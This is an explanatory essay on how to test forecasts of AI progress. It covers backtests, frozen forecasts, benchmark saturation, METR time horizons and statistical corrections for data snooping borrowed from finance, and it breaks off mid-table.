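# Frozen Forecasts and Backtests: How to Test Predictions of AI Progress

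## Backtests, frozen forecasts and the measures of AI progress

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do by some future date. People usually defend such claims in one of two ways. Some fit a curve to past measurements, point out how closely it matches them, and extend it into the future. The result is a *trend fit*. Others write down a dated prediction and wait. The prediction is a *frozen forecast* if they record it before anyone knows the outcome and don't change it afterwards. A *backtest* falls between the two. The forecaster tests a method on a period whose outcome is already known, as if that period were still in the future.

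### One series, three uses

Suppose that every June an engineer counts the parcels a sorting machine handles in a minute, and that the counts for 2021 to 2026 are 11, 12, 15, 20, 23 and 24.

She sets the last two aside and looks for a rule that fits the first four. A straight line that starts at 10 and climbs by 3 a year misses each count by 1. A curve that starts at 11 and adds the square of the number of years since 2021 passes through all four points exactly. Statisticians call data used to build or choose a rule *in-sample*, so the first four counts are in-sample. The counts for 2025 and 2026 are *out-of-sample* because they played no part in either rule.

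| June | Counted | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 2022 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| 2023 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 2024 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 2025 (held back) | 23 | 22 | 27 |
| 2026 (held back) | 24 | 25 | 36 |
| 2028 (forecast) | unknown | 31 | 60 |

On the held-back years, the line is off by 1 each time, as before, while the curve is off by 4 and then by 12. The curve also does worse than a *baseline forecast*, a simple rule that a serious method should beat. The baseline here is "no change since 2024", which is off by 3 and then by 4.

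These numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) point out that complex models fit a given dataset better than simple ones but tend to do worse out-of-sample. This is because a flexible model fits accidents in the data that do not recur. The textbook advice in *Evaluating forecast accuracy* is therefore to judge a method's accuracy only on new data, since the gaps between a fitted curve and its own data do not reliably indicate the size of true forecast errors.

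In December 2026 the engineer chooses the line, writes "31 parcels a minute in June 2028" on a dated note, and gives it to a colleague to keep. She can easily use the 2028 count to choose between her line and the curve, which predicts 60, but it will be little help in choosing between her line and a rule that predicts 32.

### Three grades of test

The engineer has now fitted known data, simulated a forecast of a known period, and forecast an unknown future. Each test is stronger than the one before. Earthquake scientists use nearly the same three tests, which *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) calls retrospective, pseudo-prospective and prospective.

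A good fit to known data is weak support for a forecasting rule because the forecaster had the answers while choosing it. Seismologists tested models entered for an Italian forecasting experiment, which began in August 2009, against older Italian earthquakes. They warn in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) that a good result might show only that a model can fit the data used to calibrate it. A bad result was more informative, since a model that cannot explain even the available data has a problem. In practice, calibration data can be harder to separate from out-of-sample data than in the parcel example. The seismologists added that it would take a separate study to work out which of the old data were out-of-sample for each model.

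A backtest tries to restore the line by allowing the forecaster to use only what was available before a chosen cut-off date. But the forecaster has usually lived through the period after the cut-off. Our engineer knew in December 2026 that the machine had not shot up to 36 parcels a minute. That may be why she thought of trying a straight line, and we could not tell from the table. Economists acknowledge this problem by calling such exercises "pseudo-out-of-sample". Diebold (2012) argued in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that simpler methods using the full sample are more compelling than backtests for choosing between models, as opposed to comparing forecasts. Holding data back leaves fewer observations for estimation.

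Earthquake scientists treat the prospective test as the gold standard because forecasters cannot remember an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But a prospective test can yield little evidence. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) asks evaluators to fix their criteria beforehand, compare a method with reasonable alternatives, and collect a large sample of forecast errors. The engineer's note will yield only one error, after eighteen months. A backtest over thirty years of counts would yield dozens in an afternoon, but readers could suspect in each case that she knew what was coming.

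### Benchmarks and saturation

AI progress is hard to count directly, so researchers usually measure it with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks on which they score AI systems, typically by the share they get right. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, described what usually happens to a benchmark in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in 2025. Systems do very poorly when the benchmark is new, developers improve them, and eventually they score either 100% or as high as anyone can reasonably expect. Some benchmarks have a "noise ceiling" below 100% because they contain faulty questions.

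A benchmark is *saturated* when systems score so high on it that it no longer tells them apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require that the top systems' scores be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top scores are close together but low, they call this stagnation, and a better kind of system may still pull ahead. To measure how close the top scores are, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap (its expected random variation). Their saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is this ratio. It runs from near 0 when the leaders are far apart to 1 when they tie.

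By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones. The count of 29 depends on a judgement call, though. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they treat a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. For example, on a test of 10,000 questions where the best system scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%, the gap is 2 points. If the test is treated as having 100 questions, the standard error of that gap is about 4 points and the index is 0.78, which they class as high saturation. If all 10,000 are counted, the standard error falls to 0.4 of a point and the index to almost zero. When they reran their own data counting every question, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking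 is therefore fairly secure, but the number of saturated benchmarks is less so.

Once leading systems score near the top of a benchmark, forecasters can no longer use it to measure much further progress. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, was a standard benchmark for years. Several leading systems now score above 90 on it, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Developers reported no MMLU score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, though they may have had reasons other than saturation, such as cost or marketing. An accurate forecast of a leading system's MMLU score in 2026 would only have predicted a number near the maximum. Scores on one benchmark also do not convert into scores on its harder successor, so nobody can combine them into one continuous record.

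### How METR measures a time horizon

METR put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale by measuring how long they take a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI system's 50% *time horizon* as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" begins with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Converting a data file from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples takes just under an hour. Speeding up a financial testing program by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

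Next, the researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average and made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the official length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one slow worker. Successes of one hour and four hours, for example, average to two hours, not two and a half. The researchers estimated the length themselves for 21 tasks where nobody had succeeded under test conditions. In the larger set of 228 tasks that METR adopted later, 29% of the lengths come from a value supplied by an expert, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

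The AI systems then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Systems nearly always succeed on tasks of a few seconds and mostly fail on tasks of many hours, so Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve to each system's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. Each system has two fitted parameters: $\beta$, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest system in the original study, $h$ was 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, read off the same curve, was about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric in the logarithm of time, so it implies a success rate of roughly 20% on tasks of just under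 four hours.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an AI system can work by itself. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

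The scale also depends on who is being timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real repair jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR's task lengths resemble the contractors' times, so an "hour" on this scale means an hour of work for a capable newcomer.

### Doubling time

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on such a plot means steady doubling. The *doubling time*, the time in which the best measured horizon doubles, was 212 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Extending the trend widens the uncertainty, since growth over three years would be 21-fold at the slow end of the interval and 85-fold at the fast end.

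The slope of the trend line is more certain than the height of any point on it. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every system's horizon is similarly overestimated, and the slope hardly changes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the figures, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. The analyst could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the slope as well as the horizons.

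Nguyen and Fithian have a more basic reservation about whether a doubling means the same thing everywhere on the scale. In their reanalysis, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

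This measure has saturated too. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, even though METR (2026) had already moved to a larger set of tasks in January. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

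The original study contains all three grades of test. The 212-day line is a trend fit. Kwa and colleagues also ran a sort of backtest in reverse. They had first measured only recent systems, and later wrote very short tasks to measure older ones. The line fitted to the 2023–2025 systems, with a doubling time of 191 days, extended back fairly well to 2019. Some of the agreement between the 191-day and 212-day figures is guaranteed, because the recent systems count towards both. They also extended the line forward to month-long tasks, and because the paper is dated March 2025, that extension is a frozen forecast.

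The researchers wanted the older systems because they judged that no extrapolation from the 2024 systems alone would be robust with so little data. Those systems had given a doubling time of about three months. A less careful forecaster could have published whichever trend supported their argument.

Freezing a forecast stops anyone from adjusting a rule to an outcome that has not happened yet. The engineer cannot have tuned her note of December 2026 to the count of June 2028. But freezing does not prevent changes in how the outcome is measured. Someone may replace the machine's counter before June 2028, or start counting envelopes as parcels. It also does not prevent selective reporting, because her colleague may be holding a dozen of her notes, each with a different number, and could later show only the most accurate one.

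## Data snooping: how searching for a fit flatters it

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) describes a fraud similar to one the colleague with a dozen notes could commit. A swindler sends free stock market newsletters to a large group of people, telling half of them that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The next issue goes only to those who received the correct prediction, and they are again split in half. If the swindler starts with 1,024 people, after ten weeks one reader will have seen ten correct predictions in a row. Every newsletter was a frozen forecast, but the reader misjudges the record because they don't know about the other 1,023 people on the list.

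Honest researchers can fool themselves in the same way when they try many models, periods or measures on the same data and report the one that looks best. This is called *data snooping*. White defined it more broadly as using the same data more than once to choose a model or draw a conclusion. He thought it practically unavoidable with time series because there is usually only one history to study, which is also true of AI progress.

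### The best of N worthless models

On any stretch of past data, luck will make a model with no real advantage over a baseline forecast look somewhat better or worse than the baseline. Dividing that apparent advantage by its standard error gives a score that follows the normal curve, centred on zero. Such a model scores above 2 about 2.3% of the time, so researchers often take a score above 2 as evidence that a model works.

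If we test 200 independent, worthless models, the chance that all of them stay below 2 is $0.977^{200}$, or about 1%, so at least one will almost certainly pass.

How well will the best one do? If $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that one score falls below $x$, the chance that all $N$ do is $\Phi(x)^N$. For large $N$ this distribution is close to a standard shape called the Gumbel distribution, whose average is its location plus $\gamma \approx 0.577$ times its scale. The location here is the height that a single score exceeds with probability $1/N$, so that on average one of the $N$ models gets above it. The scale is the further distance up to the height that a single score exceeds with probability $1/(Ne)$. Adding the two gives the formula in Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*:

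$$E[\max_N] \approx (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the value that a standard normal variable falls below with that probability. For $N = 200$ the two values are 2.576 and 2.904, so the expected best score is $0.423 \times 2.576 + 0.577 \times 2.904$, or about 2.8 standard errors above zero. A reader who thought only this model had been tested would put the chance of scoring at least this high by luck at roughly 1 in 350.

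The best score rises quickly over the first few tries and slowly after that. Ten worthless models give an expected best score of 1.57, and a thousand give only about 3.3. Trying ten versions of a trend therefore inflates the expected best score nearly half as much as trying a thousand.

Bailey and colleagues were writing about trading strategies, which investors usually judge by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. With one year of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1, so the scores above can be read as Sharpe ratios. With $y$ years of data, they shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{y}$. A longer record allows more searching, but not much more. With two years of data, the best of seven independent, worthless strategies is expected to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. With five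 years, it takes 45 strategies to reach the same ratio.

They also ran the search on 1,000 days of randomly generated prices, which had no real pattern to find. They tried 8,800 versions of a rule for trading once a month, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to give up, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test put it 2.83 standard errors above zero, with less than a 1% chance that the true ratio was negative.

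That score is close to what we would expect from 200 independent strategies, and well below the 3.8 or so expected from 8,800. Most of the versions were near-copies of each other. For example, a rule that buys on the eleventh of the month holds mostly the same positions as one that buys on the twelfth. The number of versions tried can therefore greatly overstate the size of a search, which will matter for AI trends.

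Holding data back doesn't solve the problem by itself. A researcher who tests one model after another on the held-back data until something passes has used those data to choose the model, which makes them in-sample. Holding data back also doesn't remove what the researcher already knows about that period. Bailey and colleagues praise one exception, in which the finance researchers Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on data that did not yet exist.

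### Correcting for the search

White's Reality Check tests whether the best model from a search really beats the baseline. It works like this:

1. For every model tried and every period forecast, record how much better the model did than the baseline, for instance by subtracting its squared error from the baseline's.
2. Average each model's advantage over the $n$ periods, multiply by $\sqrt{n}$, and keep the largest result.
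3. Build an artificial history by drawing periods at random from the real one. Draw them in blocks of consecutive periods, so that good and bad runs stay together, and use the same draw for every model.
4. Work out each model's average advantage in the artificial history and subtract its average in the real one. This leaves only luck. Multiply by $\sqrt{n}$ and keep the largest result again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of repeats in which luck alone does at least as well as the real winner did.

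Suppose the best of 50 rules has a p-value of 1 in 200 when tested alone. If the rules are independent, at least one will do that well in about 22% of the artificial histories, so the result is unremarkable. If the rules are near-copies, they do well or badly together in every artificial history, and the p-value stays close to 1 in 200. The usual shortcut, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests and would give 25% in both cases.

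The drawback is that the test requires a full record of the models tried, including the failures. White notes that a researcher would also need other people's records to account for their searches of the same data.

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado (2014) proposed in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, asks for less. It requires the number of independent strategies tried and how widely their Sharpe ratios varied. Multiplying the standard deviation of those ratios by the expected maximum from the formula above gives $SR_0$, the ratio that the best worthless strategy would be expected to reach. The observed ratio then has to beat $SR_0$ instead of zero:

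$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR_0}{\text{standard error of } \widehat{SR}}\right)$$

The standard error also accounts for returns that are not normally distributed, since a strategy with small steady gains and occasional huge losses can have a good Sharpe ratio until the first huge loss. The best of 200 strategies with a year of data each might have a ratio of 2.8. It looks 99.7% certain to be better than worthless when its ratio is compared with zero. That figure drops to about 50% when the ratio is compared with an $SR_0$ of 2.77.

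Another measure, the probability of backtest overfitting, tests the practice of picking the best performer. The researcher cuts the past record into, say, 16 equal blocks, treats eight as in-sample, finds the strategy that did best on them, and checks where it ranks on the other eight. The researcher repeats this for all 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks from 16. The probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the in-sample winner lands in the bottom half out-of-sample. If in-sample performance doesn't predict out-of-sample performance, that share should be about half. *Backtesting and Validation*, a course text, teaches the limit that the method's inventors proposed, which is to reject the backtest if the probability is above 5%.

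### What survived in finance

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms, written by users of the online platform Quantopian, with at least six months of market data from after each algorithm was finished. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Quantopian also recorded how often users ran backtests, and the more backtesting a user had done, the further later performance fell short of the backtest. This is the most direct evidence that the searching itself contributes to the shortfall, since a general change in the markets would not obviously affect the heaviest searchers most.

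*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of stock returns. Portfolios built on these characteristics earned 26% less between the end of the original data and publication than they had within that data, and 58% less after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data snooping and attribute the further fall to investors who read the papers and traded on them.

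Investment products did worse. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) compared the backtests of 215 strategies marketed by investment banks with their live performance. Sharpe ratios were a median 73% lower live than in the backtests, and those of the most complex strategies fell by over 30 percentage points more than those of the simplest.

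The 26% and 73% discounts from these studies shouldn't be applied directly to AI forecasts. Banks choose which strategies to sell, and a good backtest helps them sell. Traders can also compete away a pattern in stock prices once they know about it, but betting on AI progress can't slow it down. And a trading strategy's edge is tiny compared with the daily noise in prices, so luck can distort its results far more than it can distort a trend that has grown more than threefold a year. Two findings carry over more easily, which are that results shrink as the search grows and that they shrink more for complicated rules than for simple ones.

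### The choices in an AI trend

Someone who fits a line to METR's time horizons makes fewer choices than a trader, but those choices can matter a great deal. The start date is the clearest example. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024, and 210 days over the longer history.

A forecaster in early 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, might want to predict when it will reach a working month of 167 hours. That takes $\log_2 167$, or about 7.4, doublings, so the predicted date depends only on the doubling time.

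| Trend the forecaster extends | Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run, rounded | 7 months | 52 |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 45 |
| 2025 only | 135 days | 33 |
| Fast recent trend, rounded | 4 months | 30 |

Counting from March 2025, the slowest trend arrives in July 2029 and the fastest in September 2027. Kwa and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days for their long-run trend, which translates into 41 to 60 months. Both of the faster trends fall outside that range. This isn't a contradiction, because the interval measures how much chance could have affected the slope of that one line and doesn't account for the choice of line.

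Analysts can also choose the shape of the curve. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves that match the past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster could choose any of the four and truthfully report a good fit. Statistical penalties for complexity help less than they seem to. An analyst might fit two straight lines, let software find the best date for the break between them, and then show that the extra parameters are worth their penalty, but that penalty may not fully account for the software having tried every possible date. Bailey and colleagues make the same complaint about finance, noting that if a test passes 5% of bad models, a researcher needs only about 20 tries to get one through.

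A forecaster can also change the success threshold. The 50% level is a convention, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead measures the longest tasks on which an AI system is more reliable than METR's human testers. That measure doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing AI with human reliability is arguably better, because people fail long tasks too, but a forecaster who wanted a short timeline would also have a motive to choose it.

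Agreement between thresholds is weaker support than it looks. METR reads its 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% one:

$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the steepness $\beta$ stays roughly constant from one AI system to the next, the two horizons must double at the same rate. But if it changes, a system's 80% horizon can fall even as the system improves on very long tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limitations. Success on long tasks flattens the whole curve, which lowers the estimate for short tasks even if the system does as well on them as before.

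According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR adds AI systems to its chart only when it expects them to push the frontier. The trend therefore runs through record-holders, and a system with a lucky set of runs is more likely to become one. This selection raises the whole line a little, and it would also steepen the line if developers released more contenders each year than the last. The paper goes further and claims that, with systems chosen this way, a steady doubling follows almost automatically from the S-shaped curve. That conclusion is too strong, because the curve turns each system's results into a horizon but doesn't make those horizons line up by release date.

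Finally, the choice of benchmark can also affect the trend. METR found its own trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition" when it moved to a larger task set in January 2026. It did not re-measure the systems from before 2023, so nobody can compare growth on the old and new sets over the whole period. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. Statistical settings also matter more at long horizons. In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty it had mistakenly left in the curve-fitting, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

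Two options for each of these five choices would give 32 different trends, and three would give 243. These counts can't go directly into the formula for the expected maximum, because the trends use much the same data and, like the 8,800 trading rules, aren't independent. But a reader who sees only one trend can't tell how many its author tried.

### Deflating AI forecasts

Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, has tried to apply the finance corrections to AI forecasts. In *The Validation Crisis* (2026), he says the idea came from six or seven of his own failed trading strategies, each with spectacular backtests and a probability of overfitting near 90%. He saw the same pattern in published forecasts of artificial general intelligence, where a forecaster measures something over a period, fits a curve, extends it, and reports an interval that ignores how much searching went into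 the fit.

Some of the forecasts Saks examines leave plenty of room for searching. Tom Davidson's 2023 simulation of how fast AI could take over cognitive work has about 70 parameters. These form 2,415 pairs that could be varied together, but the published sensitivity analysis mostly varies one parameter at a time. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast weighs six estimates of the computing power that transformative AI would need. Two years later, Cotra changed the weights and some other assumptions, and the median date moved from about 2052 to about 2040. Saks objects that the change didn't follow a rule fixed in advance. His objection has some force, but forecasters should change their minds when they learn something, and the lack of a rule doesn't show that the new weights were worse.

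His remedy, the Deflated Capability Forecast, keeps the central estimate but widens the interval around it, using a factor adapted from the deflated Sharpe ratio. Before calculating anything, he preregistered a prediction that the method would widen the interval of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. That forecast adds up expected gains in computing power, algorithms and the practical usefulness of AI systems through 2027.

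The factor was 1.285, so a ten-year interval would grow to about 13 years. Saks had expected a factor of at least 2.3, which would have stretched it to at least 23 years. He reports the failure prominently and blames his overconfidence, since he had picked 2.3 by intuition. He thinks the method itself worked.

That last judgement is hard to check. The correction depends on how many models the forecaster tried, and Saks concedes that forecasters rarely disclose this and that outsiders often cannot count the possibilities. The uncertainty matters because AI forecasters may have tried three versions or thirty, and in that range the expected best changes much faster than in a big search, where going from 200 tries to 1,000 adds only half a standard error. A factor of 1.285 could mean that Aschenbrenner's forecast involved little searching or that Saks's assumption about the search was too generous,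 and outsiders cannot tell which.

The mathematics does not transfer cleanly either. The Sharpe ratio formulas treat returns as independent draws from a distribution that stays the same over time. AI capability keeps rising and each system builds on earlier ones, which violates both assumptions, as Saks acknowledges. A capability forecast also has no natural equivalent of the Sharpe ratio, so Saks had to construct one. Other finance tests would have too little data. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis covers 26 AI systems, and splitting that record into 16 blocks to estimate a probability of overfitting would leave most blocks with one or two systems.

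Saks also published the book himself, so readers can't rely on a publisher's or journal's review when judging the adaptation. His factor is much less secure than his general point that a reported interval is too narrow if it ignores the search behind it. That point follows from the mathematics earlier in this section and does not depend on the factor.

### Is the slope stable anyway?

Defenders of AI trend fits can reply that the finance comparison is overstated. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons has only two parameters, against Davidson's 70, and the growth it describes is large relative to its uncertainty. The long-run trend of Kwa and colleagues is 1.7 doublings a year, with a standard error of roughly 0.17, so it is about ten standard errors above zero. The best of 200 trends with no real growth would reach 2.8 standard errors. Data snooping therefore cannot have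 produced the growth itself. The open question is how much it can affect the estimated rate.

There is decent evidence that the doubling rate does not depend much on how analysts process METR's data. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, replaced METR's method of fitting a curve to each system's results and still found a doubling time of roughly four months. Saks credits METR with the nearest thing to an out-of-sample check among the forecasts he studied, because the doubling rate held when METR enlarged its task set by a third and retested the same systems. He adds, correctly, that this checks the measurements but not the extrapolation.

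ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis is the most thorough check on the human data in METR's measurements, and it found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR normally treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it rests on a couple of successful attempts or on an estimate. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed the slope.

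A 10% change in a seven-month doubling time shifts the forecast date for a 167-hour horizon by about five months. Switching from the seven-month trend to the four-month one shifts it by 22 months. The reanalysis helps little with that larger difference. ErnestScribbler describes it as a refinement of one aspect of METR's method, the human task times. It was not designed to vary the start date, the choice of AI systems, the shape of the long-run curve, the success threshold or the benchmark, which are the choices that give a forecaster the most freedom. The reanalysis therefore supports the claim that the doubling time is robust to changes in the human timings, but it provides little evidence that the doubling time is robust to those other choices.

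More reanalysis of the same systems could show the extent of that disagreement, for example by giving the arrival date under every reasonable combination of choices. But only new systems could settle whether a forecaster in early 2025 should have trusted the long-run trend or the recent one. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, much closer to the faster, recent trend, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

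## Simulated past forecasts and the hindsight that leaks into them

A forecaster in early 2025 could not wait for new systems before choosing between the long-run trend and the recent one. They could, however, ask which kind of trend would have done better at predicting earlier systems. The usual way to find out is a *walk-forward* backtest:

1. Cut the data at a past date.
2. Fit the rule to everything before the cut.
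3. Predict the next stretch and score the prediction against what happened.
4. Move the cut forward, fit the rule again with the extra data, and repeat until the record runs out.

The engineer's parcel counts illustrate the procedure. At each cut, she fits a new straight line by least squares and compares its prediction with the "no change" baseline.

| Data up to | Year predicted | Straight line | No change | Counted |
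|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2023 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 16.7 | 15 | 20 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| 2025 | 2026 | 25.8 | 23 | 24 |

The line is off by 2.0 on average and the baseline by 3.0. The engineer fits each line without the count it predicts, and she gets four errors to judge by instead of the two she got from a single split.

As with the single split, she already knew all the counts when she chose to test a straight line. This is *hindsight leakage*, in which knowledge of the outcome enters a test that is meant to exclude it. In AI forecasting, hindsight can affect the choice of measure as well as the choice of curve. A backtest of METR's time horizon with a cut in January 2024 simulates a forecast that nobody could have made, because Kwa and colleagues didn't publish the measure until March 2025. A real forecaster in January 2024 might well have extended the trend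 on MMLU, where scores would soon be close to the maximum.

### Has AI progress sped up?

The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), ran walk-forward tests on four measures of AI capability. These were its own general index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It compared eight curves, where $y$ is the measure and $t$ is time:

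| Curve | Form | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | constant pace |
| Two lines | one for reasoning models, one for the rest | a jump and a new pace |
| Broken line | a line with at most one break | one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | acceleration set by $p$ |
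| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | pace that itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | infinite value at time $t_0$ |

Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, work through a problem in writing before they answer. A straight line for the time horizon means steady doubling, so the exponential curve would mean that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The first cutoff left each curve at least four or five points to fit. It was January 2024 for the time horizon and January 2025 for WeirdML, which has a shorter history. Epoch AI then moved the cutoff forward one observation at a time and scored each curve by its root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses. It calculated this error over five forecast lengths, from the next data point to a full year, but had chosen six months as the main one beforehand, which limited data snooping. Its main conclusions held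 across four different ways of preparing the data.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The two-line curve predicted best on those three, where reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, the fourth measure, the single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. However, Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

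The two-line curve benefits from hindsight. Nobody would have drawn a separate line for reasoning models before any existed, and by April 2026 the analysts knew roughly when the pace had changed. The case for acceleration doesn't depend on that curve, because several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each of the three measures. Since so many curves did well, the test couldn't identify the growth rate. Epoch AI adds that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training is easier, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

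### A backtest followed by a real forecast

Unlike Epoch AI's study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) followed its backtest with dated forecasts. It compared six methods. Two used an S-shaped curve to predict a system's benchmark score directly, from either its release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four each used one of the same two inputs to predict a general measure of ability, then converted that into a benchmark score. That measure was either a summary of the system's results across benchmarks or its Elo rating, a chess-style score based on which of two systems' answers users prefer.

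The researchers backtested the methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks, using three cutoffs. With benchmark scores scaled so that 1 is perfect, the best method had an error of 0.082 and the worst 0.197. They chose the method that goes from release date to Elo rating to benchmark score, which had an error of 0.095, partly because the data it needs are public for most leading systems. Because they didn't choose only by lowest error, their method's result should owe less to luck than the best result from a search over many models would. However, the test was short, and some prediction windows covered only two months.

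The forecasts concerned three other benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems, Cybench of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and RE-Bench of open-ended machine-learning problems on which 1.0 is the level of human experts. For the first two, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for systems in a basic setup and for the best results that anyone would get by tuning the software around a system. The basic forecasts for January 2026 were 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench. The table gives the tuned forecasts, which are the right ones to compare with record scores, except for RE-Bench, where only a basic forecast exists. The scores for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

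| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best score, end of 2025 | Milestone and forecast date (95% interval) | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | by April 2026 |
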